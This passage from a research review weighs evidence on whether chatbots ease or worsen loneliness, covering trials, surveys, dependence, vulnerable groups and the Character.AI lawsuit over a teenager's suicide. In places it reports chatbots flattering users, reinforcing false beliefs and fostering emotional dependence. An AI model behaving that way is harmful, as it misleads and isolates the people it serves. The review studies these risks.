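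Experiments by Shi and colleagues in which people talked with strangers suggest that talking to people may be a more direct way to gain this confidence. A chatbot might help someone who is too anxious to start, but it can't show them that people are kinder than they feared.

### Evidence that could decide between the two views

Both views could be right about different people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects of flattery were concentrated in people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities, but they do not report testing whether social anxiety made a difference.

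A better trial would recruit both anxious and confident people and randomly assign them to a flattering chatbot, a warm chatbot that disagrees with them when it should, or no chatbot. It would run for six months or more. Participants would record on their phones whom they talked to, who started the conversation and whether they mentioned anything personal. If approval builds confidence, anxious people with the flattering chatbot should start more conversations than those with no chatbot. If it mainly makes friction with other people harder to tolerate, they should start fewer, or drop friends who disagree with them. The trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

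A much cheaper study could test whether standards rise. After a few weeks with their chatbot, participants would describe a problem to a trained listener who didn't know which group they were in and who gave everyone the same sympathetic but mildly critical response. If people who had used the flattering chatbot found the listener less understanding than other participants did, they would be judging the same human behaviour by a higher standard. The researchers could then take the chatbot away and repeat the conversation a month later to see whether the difference had disappeared.

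## Whether chatbot use makes people lonelier

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social contact than one wants, or less satisfying contact. Someone can be lonely at a crowded party, while a person who lives alone and likes it may not be lonely at all. Discussions of chatbots and loneliness often mix up three claims:

- Talking to a chatbot eases loneliness for a while.
- Using chatbots for a long time makes people lonelier.
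- Lonely people use chatbots more than other people do.

These claims can all be true. Alcohol, for example, may appeal most to anxious people, help them get through a party, and make them more anxious over the years.

### Why a correlation fits several explanations

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 200 use a chatbot for company. Of those users, 80 (40%) are lonely, compared with 160 (20%) of the other 800 people.

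A third of the 240 lonely people in the survey use a chatbot for company, compared with 16% of everyone else. Chatbot use may have caused some of this loneliness. If only 20% of the users would have been lonely without a chatbot, then chatbots made 40 people lonely. But the same figures would appear if chatbots had no effect on anyone and lonely people were more likely to use them.

The chatbot might even have helped. If 100 of its 200 users were lonely before they started using it and 20 of them no longer are, the survey would again find 80 lonely users.

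### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that chatbots ease loneliness comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Participants talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing, and reported how lonely they felt before and after. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the other person did, and more than the videos. People also tended to underestimate how much the companion would help.

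To find out why the empathetic companion helped, the researchers compared it with both an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot limited to a few tasks. The chatbot's skill at conversation explained part of the benefit, but feeling heard explained more.

People who rate their loneliness just before and just after a chat can easily guess what result the researchers want. The team therefore ran another experiment in which they asked participants about loneliness only after the chat. They still found a benefit, so the relief is probably real.

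How long the relief lasts is less clear. In a week-long experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on novelty alone. But a chatbot could relieve loneliness after each conversation without making people less lonely in general. To find out whether it does, researchers have to ask people how lonely they feel at times when they haven't just been talking to the chatbot, preferably over months.

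Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), has also found that people feel socially connected straight after talking to a chatbot, but she doubts that this is much evidence about the long term. "I think of chatbots as being like potato chips," she says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She thinks people who are starved of company may as well use chatbots, as long as the chatbots don't replace better kinds of contact.

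### What the OpenAI and MIT trial can show

The month-long trial that OpenAI ran with MIT could not have shown that ChatGPT makes people lonely, although it is often taken as evidence of this. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the 981 participants to nine conditions, all of which involved using ChatGPT. Each condition combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. OpenAI says the trial aimed to find out how particular features and types of use affect loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

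Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could show whether voice chats leave people lonelier than text chats, but not whether either leaves them lonelier than using no chatbot. Even if all nine groups had become lonelier over the month, the cause might have been the time of year.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported differences between the conditions. For example, people who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned condition, so neither difference is reliable.

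This null result is fairly informative because about 327 people used each form of ChatGPT, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Large differences between text and voice, or between personal and non-personal topics, are therefore unlikely over a month, but smaller ones remain possible.

The finding that remains in the revised version is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* lists these outcomes as greater loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and less time with other people.

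Since participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, this is only a correlation. Two participants could be equally lonely on the first day, but one goes through a break-up in the second week, starts talking to ChatGPT for 40 minutes a night, and ends the month lonelier than the other. The break-up would have caused both her heavy use and her increased loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't solve this problem, because these two started out the same.

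She might also have been even lonelier without ChatGPT. Or those 40 minutes might have kept her from phoning a friend. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, and Cathy Fang has warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm. To test that, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for instance by limiting some people to five minutes a day and asking others to talk for half an hour.

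### A classmate, a journal and a supportive chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues compared chatbot use with two other activities in a study of 296 first-semester university students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with a chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in.

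Only the students who texted a classmate were less lonely two weeks later. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood right after talking to Sam than after writing.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. However, students were more likely to return empathy to a person, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else. The experiment didn't test this idea, though it may be right. A simpler explanation is that the benefit may have come from gaining a potential friend on campus rather than from anything in the messages. Two first-years who text every day can arrange to have lunch, and these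 pairs were the most likely to keep in touch after the study.

The study's results don't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Students who talked to the chatbot, Sam, were no worse off than those who kept a journal. Dunn says that university students have plenty of people to meet, so a chatbot could be more useful to someone who doesn't.

### Two trials of Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the 21-day trial that compared an AI companion (Replika) with word games, also measured loneliness. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure that includes a sense of belonging.

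The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, close to what Cohen called a medium effect. It is good evidence against a large effect in three weeks, but it could easily have missed a small one in either direction.

The groups did differ for a while in how much they wanted company. The questions were about whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company right then. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika users' average desire to connect with others was 1.95 after a week, compared with 1.46 for the people who played games. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end. This is hard to interpret, because Replika may have made people like conversation more or made them notice that they lacked it.

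Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to the effects. Those who saw Replika as more human-like were much more likely to say it had helped their social life, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.71, but they scored no better than other users on the social health scale. Some people attributed a mind to the word games, and those who did so more strongly reported more social impact, at least in the first week. These results are a reason to be cautious about testimonials from people who say a companion has transformed their relationships.

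A trial in China had a much more positive result. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups, according to *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025). One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, which included regularly sharing their feelings, having deep conversations, completing psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. The other had the usual support, such as mental health events and access to counselling. The Replika group was significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. It also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations.

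Both groups were about equally lonely at the start, so the usual tendency of very lonely people to improve can't explain the difference between them. The result is strong evidence against the claim that using a companion for months inevitably makes people lonelier.

The study is weaker evidence that Replika itself was responsible for the improvement. One group followed a structured programme, while the other had services that students could ignore. Following any structured programme for months, perhaps with a journal or a workbook, might have helped too. As Hedrih notes, the students also probably knew which group was supposed to improve, which could have affected their answers about loneliness.

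Some trials of emotional chatbot use don't measure loneliness over time. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, had 89 people use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for five weeks while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. But the researchers measured loneliness only when selecting participants, so the study can't show whether the growing attachment left people more or less lonely.

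### A year of repeated surveys

Few trials last longer than a month, so the evidence on longer periods comes mostly from surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Every four months they asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

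Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness rose before chatbot use, as we would expect if loneliness drives people to chatbots, or after it, as we would expect if chatbots make people lonelier. Both effects can happen, and the researchers tested for both.

They measured loneliness in two ways and got different answers:

| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (a broader measure) |
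|---|---|---|
| Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? | Yes | No significant effect |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the first finding doesn't depend on which measure is used.

Dunn thinks the measures differ because social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. Using a chatbot for a few months might make someone feel more isolated without changing their view of whether they belong. This is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance. Answers to one question vary more by accident than an average of several does, and testing two measures gives researchers two chances to find an effect. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

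The order of events also doesn't establish the cause. Suppose a man slowly drifts apart from his closest friend. In spring he begins to chat with an AI in the evenings, and by summer he feels isolated. The chatbot use came before the isolation, but the fading friendship could have caused both. The researchers asked about major events such as break-ups and relocations, which helps, but a fading friendship isn't the kind of event such a list includes.

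Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% reported social use of chatbots in any one survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. If chatbot use and loneliness strongly increased each other, average use might be expected to rise. But it could also stay level if some people were in such a spiral while others lost interest.

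### Companionship on Character.AI

People who use the same companion app can have very different levels of well-being. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Their six-question measure of well-being covered loneliness, mood, life satisfaction, social support and belonging, so a lower score doesn't always mean more loneliness.

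About 12% of users said they used the app mainly for companionship. Their well-being was about half a standard deviation lower than that of other users, and the gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason, which fits the claim that lonely people seek out chatbots.

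More intensive use in general, however, was associated with higher well-being. Someone who spends hours writing adventure stories with a favourite character may be enjoying a hobby. Counting only hours on the app would group this person with someone who has nobody else to talk to.

The categories overlap, though. About half of participants used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot, including many who had given another main reason for using it. Among those who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The 12% may therefore be unusually aware of being lonely, rather than the only people who use the app for company.

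Stanford's article about this study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, states that people with few offline contacts "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't know how lonely anyone had been before using the chatbot. Their results would look the same if unhappy people with few friends had gone to Character.AI for company and it had no effect on them.

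Even the direction of the correlation varies between studies. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely. Both this survey and the American one found only correlations, so they don't prove that chatbots help or harm users.

### Whether chatbots take the place of people

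The most common explanation of how chatbots could make people lonelier is displacement, in which a person gives a chatbot time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to other people. An hour with a chatbot counts as displacement if it replaces an hour with a friend, but not if it replaces an hour of television.

A general decline in conversation doesn't show that chatbots are to blame, because the decline began before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019. Texting had probably replaced some of the conversation.

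In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at whether chatbot use replaces time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. They conclude that reduced in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and low well-being.

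The evidence for this is weaker than a year-long study might suggest. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell after people began using chatbots heavily or had always been low. Someone who moves to a new town may see fewer people, use Character.AI more and feel worse, even though the app didn't replace any in-person contact. How intensively people used chatbots at the start also had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later.

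The association is also small. One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which in turn was associated with only about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. 63% of participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this uneven dropout, but it may help explain why intensive use was associated with higher well-being in their earlier survey and lower well-being in this one.

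Gupta, Saxena and Kataria also found a conflict between feeling better and staying connected to other people, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*. In their *Psychology & Marketing* paper, 167 students read a scenario in which they talked to a chatbot with either high or low emotional intelligence. Those who imagined the more emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but weaker social well-being, which covers face-to-face relationships and community involvement. Both effects appeared to come from feeling close to the chatbot. In a second experiment with 350 students, the effects were larger when students imagined the chatbot in their room through augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real world.

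The students in these experiments spent only a few minutes imagining a chatbot, so their answers don't show that anyone's friendships suffered. The answers show what students expect such a chatbot to do to them, or how appealing other people seem while they are thinking about it. The researchers also collected comments from real Replika users, one of whom said they had hardly any time left to see friends. These comments are better evidence that chatbot use displaces time with friends for some people, but they don't show how often this happens.

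Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This experiment measured what people said they had done, whereas the students in the augmented reality study only imagined using a chatbot.

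### Taking AI away for two weeks

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of displacement so far. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from another device.

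People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, half of what Cohen called a small effect, and the data are consistent with a reduction anywhere from almost zero to about 0.19. Those who gave up AI also saw more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

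About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small practical exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. These exchanges help people stay in touch, even though they are not about friendship. If this is right, using a chatbot could make a person lonelier even if they never confide in it or become attached to it.

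Participants' comments give this idea only modest support. When the researchers asked people who had given up AI how their social life had changed, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% reported little or no change. Fewer than 8% mentioned asking people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention during conversations, which might also happen after giving up any other absorbing app.

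How much time people normally spent on AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. If every hour with a chatbot were simply taken from other people, the heaviest users should have gained the most. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Perhaps they had got out of the habit of asking others, and habits may depend more on how long people have used a chatbot than on how much they use it each day.

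The experiment may also overstate the effect. As in the experiment on quitting Facebook and Instagram, participants' expectations may have affected their answers. The two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and the larger bonus may also have made them feel better about the experience. In the comparison group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI for two weeks. If the comparison group lost its least lonely members, it would have looked lonelier than it really was. The researchers used statistical methods to account for the dropouts, and alternative analyses gave similar results.

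On the other hand, about a fifth of the people in the two-week group who finished the experiment didn't fully comply. This would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is.

Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness remained and was, if anything, larger (0.16 standard deviations). But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it less, but among participants who shared their usage records, the difference in use was not significant. If those who gave up AI had largely gone back to ChatGPT, the lasting effect must have come from something else, such as revived friendships or a more favourable view of their own social life.

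### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Design | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Randomised experiments | One session to one week | Another person, videos or doing nothing | Less lonely after using a companion |
| Fang and colleagues | Randomised trial, 981 people | 28 days | Other versions of ChatGPT and other topics | No significant effect of condition; heavier voluntary users did worse |
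| Li and colleagues | Randomised trial, 296 students | Two weeks | Texting a classmate or writing a journal | Only those who texted a classmate became less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomised trial, 183 people | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Lu and Guo | Randomised trial, 120 very lonely students | Five months | Usual student support | Less lonely with a Replika programme |
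| Zhao and colleagues | Randomised trial, 625 ChatGPT users | Two weeks, with a later follow-up | Giving up AI for one day | Slightly less lonely without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | Repeated surveys, 2,149 people | 12 months | None | More use predicted more isolation, but not less social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues, first survey | One survey, 1,131 people | None | Other Character.AI users | Lower well-being among those who mainly wanted companionship |
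| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | Two surveys, 439 people in both | 12 months | Other Character.AI users | Lower well-being with sustained use |
| Gupta and colleagues | Imagined scenarios, 167 and 350 students | One session | A less emotionally intelligent chatbot | Better psychological but weaker social well-being |

Differences in when researchers measured loneliness and what they compared the chatbot with explain much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot helped as much as a person did in a single session, when people get little from each other except conversation, which a chatbot can also provide. Li and colleagues found that a chatbot helped less than two weeks of texting a classmate, who may become a friend. Both results make sense if chatbots comfort people well but do little to give them a social life.

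What the chatbot is compared with matters just as much in the longer trials. A companion chatbot did better than the usual support in the Chinese study, about as well as word games or a journal in two others, and worse than a classmate. These results don't contradict each other, because the trials compared chatbots with different alternatives. For someone deciding whether to talk to a chatbot, the relevant comparison is with what they would do otherwise.

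Participants' initial loneliness probably explains part of the difference between the two Replika trials. Lu and Guo chose severely lonely students, who had a lot of room to improve, while Guingrich and Graziano did not select people for loneliness. The Chinese students also had a detailed plan for using Replika, whereas the American participants could talk about anything they liked.

Sample size explains some of the remaining differences between the trials' results. A trial with 80 or 100 people per group would usually fail to detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, so the lack of significant differences in the small trials is no reason to dismiss that effect. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues was much larger, but it compared chatbots only with each other.

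Apart from the Japanese survey, the correlational studies have the least favorable results. This would be expected if lonely people seek out chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found they do, because their existing loneliness can then look like an effect of chatbot use. Folk and Dunn's finding about emotional isolation is still a reason to take long-term harm seriously, since it covers a year and most trials cover less than a month.

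The two trials that included people who used little or no AI are the hardest to reconcile. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, chatbot users had, if anything, better well-being than people without AI. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people became less lonely when they gave AI up. The trials reported different outcomes, and they also changed people's lives in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues added four conversations a week about personal problems, which may have replaced worrying alone. Zhao and colleagues took away a tool that people used every day for work, recipes and shopping, and some of them had to ask another person instead.

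## Who is most at risk

Trials have mostly found small average effects. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, for example, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations when people gave up AI. Such an average could reflect slight harm to many users or greater harm to a vulnerable few.

The number of severe cases depends on whether chatbots make everyone slightly lonelier or a few people much lonelier. Suppose that loneliness scores follow a bell curve and that 2% of people are severely lonely before using chatbots. If chatbots raised everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, about 5 more people in every 1,000 would become severely lonely. If they instead raised the scores of a random tenth of people by a full standard deviation, the average would rise by the same amount, but about 13 more people in every 1,000 would become severely lonely. A company could then protect only the affected tenth,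 if it could identify them, whereas harm spread across all users would require changing the chatbot for everyone.

Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, so the effect probably wasn't limited to people who confide in a chatbot, though a minority of the group could still have accounted for it. Research on dependence itself points more towards a small, vulnerable group. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, describes dependence-like use as documented in some subgroups, but finds that nobody has yet measured the causal effect across a whole population.

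### Loneliness, anxious attachment and seeing the chatbot as human

Loneliness could make people more likely to become dependent on a chatbot. It could also change how much the chatbot helps or harms them. For example, lonely people may be more likely than others to feel better for having one.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports a survey of 666 Chinese adults, most of whom used companion apps. The survey measured how dependent people were and how well their conversations with the AI met their psychological needs, such as feeling free to express themselves and feeling accepted. People whose needs were better met tended to be more dependent. This link was stronger among lonelier people, which makes loneliness a moderator (a factor that changes the size of an effect or the strength of a link). For someone of average loneliness, one standard deviation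 more need satisfaction was associated with about 0.32 standard deviations more dependence. The figure was about 0.23 for people one standard deviation less lonely than average and 0.40 for people one standard deviation lonelier.

The result is fragile because a good deal of it comes from a small, mixed group of 83 people who used products other than the five named companion apps. The moderation was much stronger in that group. Among the 583 people who mainly used one of the five apps, it was weaker and no longer significant.

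Loneliness was also a poor predictor of dependence. The correlation was 0.19, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for need satisfaction and how much users saw the chatbot as human. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 17% of the loneliest tenth of users are also among the most dependent tenth, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. A company that offered help only to the loneliest tenth would miss about five in six of the most dependent tenth.

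People with anxious attachment worry that those they care about will leave, and they want a lot of reassurance. A chatbot can reassure them at any hour, so they may plausibly come to depend on one. In the Chinese survey, anxious attachment strengthened the link between need satisfaction and dependence about as much as loneliness did. But this analysis was exploratory, and the anxiously attached people were largely the same people who were lonely, so anxious attachment may not be a separate risk.

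Seeing the chatbot as human predicted dependence much better, with a correlation of 0.56. Part of this correlation probably comes from overlap between the questions. To measure how human the chatbot seemed, the researchers asked whether it could understand the user's emotions. One of the statements they used to measure dependence was "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person." People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other, whether or not they have trouble doing without the chatbot. Dependence could also come first, since people may see more humanity in something they already rely on.

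The evidence on trust comes mainly from the OpenAI and MIT trial. In an exploratory analysis in the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the month, and people who readily form attachments to others tended to be lonelier. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so people may have trusted the chatbot because it had already helped them.

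### Why flattery seems to work on everyone

In the experiments on flattery, by contrast, the effect did not detectably vary with people's social ties or prior trust in AI. This suggests that flattery can also affect people who are neither isolated nor credulous.

The failure to find a more susceptible group isn't conclusive, because a difference between groups is much harder to detect than an average effect. Suppose researchers divide a trial into two equal halves, one lonely and one not, and estimate the effect in each. The difference between those two estimates is twice as uncertain as the estimate for the whole trial. They would therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as many to detect a difference half that size. Some of flattery's average effects were only just detectable, so the experiments could easily have missed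 a group twice as susceptible as the rest.

### People with few human ties

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* provides the most detailed evidence on older people. In spring 2026 the researchers surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 had recently used AI for company, reassurance or sharing their feelings. They also counted the relatives and friends each person could talk to or ask for help. Loneliness scores ran from 3 to 9.

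| Human ties | Loneliness of AI companionship users compared with nonusers |
|---|---|
| Few (lower quartile) | 1.6 points lower |
| Typical (median) | 1.1 points lower |
| Many (upper quartile) | 0.7 points lower |

Company from a chatbot was associated with less loneliness, but users who were more dependent on it, meaning they found it harder to do without, were lonelier. Each extra point on a five-point dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people who used the chatbot equally often and had similar human ties.

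The gap between users and nonusers is too large to take at face value. At typical levels of human contact, it is about 0.7 standard deviations, seven times the effect of giving up AI in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and in the opposite direction. The researchers adjusted for education, health, bereavement and confidence with smartphones, but they didn't know how lonely anyone had been before using AI. The people who took it up may already have been more outgoing. The link with dependence could also run the other way, with the loneliest users coming to rely most on the chatbot.

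The sample may also be unusual. The researchers recruited participants through community health centres, and 39% of the participants used AI for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at 1% among people aged 65 and over in the United States.

Other studies differ on whether people with few social ties gain or lose most. Character.AI users with small social networks who sought companionship had lower well-being. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports that, among students surveyed three times, support from a chatbot predicted less loneliness later but also more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from real people benefited more and faced less risk, the reverse of the pattern in Guangzhou.

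Age might affect the risk. A student who avoids classmates by talking to a chatbot misses chances to make friends, while a widower whose friends have died may have few such chances. No study has tested this directly.

### Existing depression

In a survey covering all 50 US states, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) found that people who used AI more tended to be more depressed, though the size of the difference varied with age (*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*). The purpose of use also seems to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning.

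The review also covers a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If that holds up elsewhere, depression is more a cause of dependence than a result of it. Chatbots might still be unsafe for depressed people, since an average across all adolescents could hide harm to the most depressed.

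Delusions are a separate harm, because a chatbot can reinforce false beliefs in someone who doesn't depend on it emotionally. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews reports of people whose conversations with a chatbot may have reinforced such beliefs.

### How many young people use chatbots for comfort

Young adults are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. In Pew's survey of American adults, 20% of those under 30 had done so, compared with 13% of people aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those aged 65 and over.

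Teenagers appear to use chatbots for emotional support less than young adults do. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Pew in autumn 2025 (*How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). While 64% used chatbots, only 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The share who had used them for emotional support or advice was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among white teenagers. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot.

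Other surveys give higher figures. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

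That last category is very broad. One 17-year-old told NPR that she asks a chatbot to prioritise her tasks when she feels overwhelmed. She might well count as an emotional user in the JED survey, but probably not in Pew's.

Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey that NPR reports, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

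### The Gallup study of 16 countries

In the largest recent study of young people, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed almost 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led to the AI friendship or the other way round.

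Around 93% had at least one close in-person friend. If both figures applied to a single country, at least 26% of its young people (93 + 33 − 100) would have a close friend and have used AI as a companion. That is about four in five of the 33% who had used AI this way. So most of them have a close friend, although the few who don't may be most at risk.

Home life seems to matter much more than online habits to how young people rate their lives. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that young people who had comfortable household finances, always felt safe at home and got on well with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher out of 10 than those in the opposite circumstances. Of the online activities the researchers measured, only scrolling through short videos was linked to lower ratings after accounting for other factors.

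These results are also only correlations, and in 14 of the 16 countries the researchers used non-random online samples. But they suggest that AI friendship and loneliness may be linked because they share a cause. Feeling unsafe at home, for example, might make a teenager both lonely and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

### What developmental psychologists expect

*Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (Nagata, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes adolescence as a sensitive period in which young people's health is particularly vulnerable. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, says in *Contemporary Pediatrics* (2026) that chatbots might replace time with other people, and that teenagers who get used to an agreeable AI might form unrealistic expectations of relationships. A 13-year-old who gets used to constant approval has far fewer years of friendships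 to compare it with than an adult does.

Psychologists have not shown much of what they expect about who is most at risk. In the JED survey, students who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but the charity's head of research told NPR that the cause was unclear. Maheux thinks it may run both ways, with struggling children seeking out AI that then makes things worse. She bases this on preliminary data, and the Chinese study of adolescents supports only the first part, that struggling children seek out AI.

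Hopelab's *we still have time* describes a UNC team's review of published social science on adolescents and AI. The team called this research "a field in its earliest stages". Less than 15% of the developmental research concerned mental health. The main trials of chatbots and loneliness recruited adults, including university students, so they can't show whether a 14-year-old would react differently.

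### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two deaths have shaped much of the public debate about teenagers and chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google.

Her complaint alleges that he became dependent on the app's characters, especially one. It also alleges that he withdrew from people, left his school basketball team and found ways back to the app when his parents took his phone away. According to the complaint, he wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. If the allegations are accurate, he showed all the main signs of emotional dependence.

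Character.AI expressed sympathy and pointed to new safety measures. It argued in court that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say. Google said that it had not built or run the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the parties had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app contributed to his death.

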